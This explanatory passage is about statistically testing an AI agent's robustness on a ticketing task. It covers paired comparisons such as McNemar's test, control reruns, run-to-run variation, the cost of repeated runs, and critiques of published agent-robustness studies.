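| Change | What the tester tells the agent | Expected relation | What the scripted solution confirms |
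|---|---|---|---|
| New tickets (seeds 101 to 200) | The new request | About the same success rate on average | Every new task has a solution that the check accepts |
| Dark theme | Nothing | The same chance of success on each task | The same calls change the database in the same way |
| Tools renamed `tool_1` to `tool_5` | The new names, with full descriptions | The same chance of success on each task | The same calls under the new names change the database in the same way |

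For new tickets, only the averages should match, because individual tickets differ in difficulty.

The script does not use the screenshots, so it would succeed even in a theme with black text on a black background. The dark theme therefore needs a second check. A text-recognition program can read the ticket numbers, names and priorities from both sets of screenshots, or a person can read a sample.

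For the renamed version, the tester assigns the numbers in random order and renames the parameters. The tester must also remove the old names from the descriptions and error messages, since a message such as "set_priority: unknown value" would reveal one of them. Such details are easy to miss. Zheng and colleagues cite a study of tools for detecting software defects, which found that many publicly shared code changes meant to preserve a program's behavior altered it.

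### Control versions

Two more versions help to interpret the results. The first reruns the original tasks unchanged. The second uses the new tool names without descriptions.

The scripted solution also succeeds without descriptions, because it has the list that matches old names to new ones. This shows the task is still possible, but the agent doesn't have the list. If the agent tries `tool_4` to see what happens, it may close a customer's ticket and fail. The tester should therefore expect only that the agent does no better than it does with descriptions, not that it reaches the original success rate.

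| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Original and plain rerun | Chance variation between runs |
| Original and new tickets | Dependence on the particular tickets, plus any difference in difficulty |
| Original and dark theme | Dependence on the look of the pages |
| Original and new names with descriptions | Dependence on familiar names, plus the extra effort of looking tools up |
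| New names with and without descriptions | The value of the descriptions when the names don't help |

The comparison with new tickets is useful mainly if someone trained the agent or adjusted its instructions on the original tasks, because otherwise both sets are equally new to it.

The original and the version without descriptions differ in both names and descriptions, so comparing them would mix two effects. Experiments with tools called `func_1` and so on suggested that descriptions can matter a great deal. To find out how much information the original names carry, a tester can add a version that keeps those names but has no descriptions.

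The order of the runs also matters. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that routes 93 percent of support tickets correctly on Monday but only 71 percent on Wednesday, because the provider has updated the model without notice. A tester who ran the original version on Monday and the renamed one on Wednesday would blame the new names for the drop. Running all versions in random order over the same period avoids this.

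### Ten fewer tasks solved

Suppose the agent solves 70 of the 100 original tasks and 60 of the same tasks with the new names and full descriptions.

| | Solved with new names | Failed with new names | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with original names | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| Failed with original names | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The result was the same both times in 80 tasks, so these tasks don't show which version is harder for the agent. The other 20 were 15 losses and 5 gains. If the names made no difference, each of the 20 would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain.

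McNemar's exact test calculates how often 20 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 15 to 5. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 tosses. The number with five heads or fewer is

1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 + 15,504 = 21,700.

Equally many have five tails or fewer, so the probability is 43,400 / 1,048,576, or about 0.04. This is the test's p-value.

If the tester ignored the pairing and compared 70 out of 100 with 60 out of 100, the p-value would be about 0.14. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because many tasks are easy in both versions or hard in both, and this variation between tasks no longer obscures the difference between versions.

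The estimated loss is 10 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 18.5, so the effect of the new names could be very small or serious. A p-value of 0.04 is also less convincing if the tester made several comparisons. With three independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 14 percent.

### Sixteen changed results when nothing changed

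In the plain rerun, the agent again solves 70 tasks, but it fails 8 that it solved the first time and solves 8 that it had failed. A tester who counted every changed result as a defect would report 16 defects, although nothing in the test had changed. The same method would report 20 defects for the renamed tools, only four more. The evidence that the new names did harm is the imbalance: with them, the agent fails 15 tasks it had solved and solves only 5 it had failed.

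Retesting only the tasks that the agent solved the first time is also misleading, because it selects tasks on which the agent was lucky and leaves no room for gains. In the plain rerun, the agent solves 62 of those 70 tasks, an apparent loss of 11 percent. With the new names it solves 55, but about half of that apparent loss would have occurred without the renaming.

Real agents vary at least this much. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 agent configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For a single configuration, the best and worst of the ten success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. If chance affects each task independently, a standard deviation of that size implies that about 22 of every 100 results would differ between two runs of the same configuration,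 compared with 16 in the invented example.

Setting the model's *temperature* to zero, which should make it always choose the most probable next token, did not remove the variation. In two runs at this setting, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens about a bug in a web framework. It then began to search for a class in one run and put the fix in the wrong place, while in the other it began to check the source code and succeeded.

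Scores on long office tasks can vary even more between attempts. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software and gives partial credit, reports that a Qwen model scored 0.80 and 0.10 on two attempts at the same task.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the total variance in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs. In the ticketing example, the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Since 16 percent of the results changed in the rerun, the variance between runs is half of 0.16, or 0.08. The intraclass correlation is therefore (0.21 − 0.08) / 0.21 = 0.62. OpenApps made a related comparison between the spread of results within one version and across versions.

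### What repeated runs add, and what they cost

McNemar's test already allows for chance variation when it compares the two versions overall, but one run per task isn't enough to tell which of the 15 lost tasks failed because of the new names. The plain rerun lost 8 tasks, so perhaps half of the 15 failed by chance.

To find out, the tester can run each of the 15 tasks five more times in both versions, for a total of 150 runs. If a task succeeds all five times with the old names and never with the new ones, chance is an unlikely explanation, because two equally hard versions would produce that result at most 0.25⁵, or about 0.1 percent, of the time. Four successes with the old names and two with the new ones would be weak evidence of a difference. The first runs don't count toward these totals, because the tester chose the tasks for having succeeded with the old names and failed with the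 new ones.

Repeated runs also make the overall comparison more precise. When nothing has changed, the difference between two single runs of the 100 tasks has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. Averaging five runs per version reduces this to 1.8. But the tester learns little about other tickets by rerunning the same 100 tasks. Using those extra runs on new tasks, which the generator can easily produce, gives a better estimate of the average effect on tickets in general.

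A full test with five runs per task needs 2,500 runs, 500 for each of five versions: the original, the new tickets, the dark theme and the two sets of renamed tools. The repeated original runs also serve as the plain rerun. The test would cost about $295 at the roughly 12 cents per task that WebPageBench reported for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Bhardwaj puts a complex run with a leading model at $5 to $15, which would raise the total to between $12,500 and $37,500, but his own 7,605 runs cost $227, or about 3 cents each.

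Monitoring every scenario separately costs much more. Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a drop of 10 percentage points in one scenario takes about 100 runs, so checking 50 scenarios takes 5,000 runs and costs $25,000 to $75,000 with complex tasks. One hundred runs per scenario may be too few. With the same error rates, the standard formula gives about 190 runs to detect a drop from 70 to 60 percent if the original rate is known, and nearly 400 per version if it isn't.

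To save runs, Bhardwaj uses a sequential test, which checks the evidence after each run and stops as soon as the answer is clear. In his experiments, this reduced the number of runs by 78 percent. The verdict can be pass, fail or, when there is too little evidence, inconclusive. He also reuses recordings of earlier runs, without using the model again. A tester still needs new runs after a renaming, because the old recordings don't show how the agent responds to the new names.

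### The same problem in Atari research

Reinforcement-learning researchers had often compared algorithms using very few runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examined a benchmark of 26 Atari games that allows only two to three hours of play per game. Most published results on it came from three or five training runs. The team ran five algorithms 100 times each, then drew smaller samples from these runs to see how much results based on so few runs depended on luck.

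They also compared one algorithm with itself, the equivalent of a plain rerun. The median scores across games from two sets of 100 runs could still differ by 20 percent. They estimate that a reliable median needs 50 to 100 runs, more than most projects can carry out. On Procgen, they found that several published improvements had only a 50 to 70 percent chance of beating the older method on a randomly chosen game.

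They mainly recommend reporting an interval calculated with a *stratified bootstrap*. For each game, a program randomly draws as many runs as the game has, putting each one back before the next draw, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the overall score from this sample, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of the scores form the interval. In the ticketing test, the program would redraw the five runs of each task in each version and recalculate the difference in success rates. In the Atari experiments, the intervals were good with ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

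Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests, because readers tend to treat the result as a yes-or-no answer. For the ticketing agent, "a loss of 10 points, plausibly between 1.5 and 18.5" is more informative than "p = 0.04", but a tester can report both.

Their run counts don't apply directly to language-model agents, because each of their runs trained a new agent from scratch, while every run in the ticketing test uses the same trained model. Their preferred summary score, which averages the middle half of all results to limit the influence of extreme game scores, is also unsuitable here. With pass-or-fail results, it would turn success rates of 70 and 60 percent into 90 and 70 percent, doubling the difference.

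### How published tests handle chance

The ticketing test compares final states, as Gupta did for reworded requests. One of Gupta's four subject areas is customer support, where the tools include `update_ticket`, `close_ticket` and `escalate_ticket`. Agents there sometimes closed tickets they should have escalated.

Each model attempted 20 tasks at three levels of rewording, with and without tool faults, using two agent designs and two runs each. That makes 480 episodes per model, or eight per task at each level of rewording. Two tasks that always failed after rewording would therefore more than account for the drop in the success rate.

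Each setting was run twice, so the data show how much results vary by chance. In customer support without tool faults, agents of one design succeeded in 91.7 percent of single runs, but both runs succeeded in only 83.3 percent of pairs, so in about one pair in six, one run succeeded and the other failed. Gupta doesn't report confidence intervals or compare the effect of rewording with this variation, although the repeated runs make it possible to separate the two.

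Rabanser and colleagues measured chance variation and sensitivity to changes separately. They ran each task five times with 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They then changed the naming conventions and data formats of the tools and calculated

robustness = min(success rate after the change / original success rate, 1).

For the renamed ticketing tools, this is 60 / 70 = 0.86. The score can't exceed 1, so chance gains don't fully offset chance losses. With single runs of the 100 ticketing tasks, an agent unaffected by the change would score about 0.98 on average. That bias is small, but it could matter when comparing models that all score close to 1.

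Most models scored close to 1 after the tool changes, but the models differed more when requests were paraphrased. The 10-point loss in the invented example is therefore not a forecast for current agents. Rabanser and colleagues caution that they tested only some of the changes that agents meet in practice.

de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, tested seven models on 19 science and mathematics problems. Despite the title, the models only wrote answers and used no tools. Each problem came in eight versions: unchanged, paraphrased, with its facts reordered, longer, shorter, in an academic setting, in a business setting, and with a potentially distracting contrast added.

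A separate program turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar it was to a reference solution. An answer counted as stable if its similarity score changed by less than 0.05. Qwen3-30B-A3B was the most stable model, at 79.6 percent, and gpt-oss-20b the least, at 27.0 percent. This score can miss differences that matter in a ticketing system, since "the priority is now high" and "the priority is now low" are very similar sentences. The limit of 1,024 tokens per answer may also have cut off models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1.

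The researchers conclude that larger models are less robust, but their stability rates support this in only one of the three model families tested at two sizes. Qwen3-235B-A22B was less stable than its smaller relative (69.7 percent), while the larger Hermes and gpt-oss models were more stable than the smaller ones.

The unchanged version is a rerun of the original problem, which is the right control for chance. But the models answered each version only once, at a temperature of 0.7. The published stability rates match counts out of 152, which is 19 problems times all eight versions, so they include the unchanged problems and the added contrasts, which the researchers don't regard as strictly preserving the meaning. A statistical test did find that the type of change affected every model's scores, so the results aren't due only to chance. However, the contrasts alone could have produced that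 finding, because they lowered the average score of all seven models. The researchers acknowledge that one answer per version can't show the full range of a model's behavior. With several answers per version, they could subtract the variation among answers to the unchanged problem from the variation that follows a rewording.
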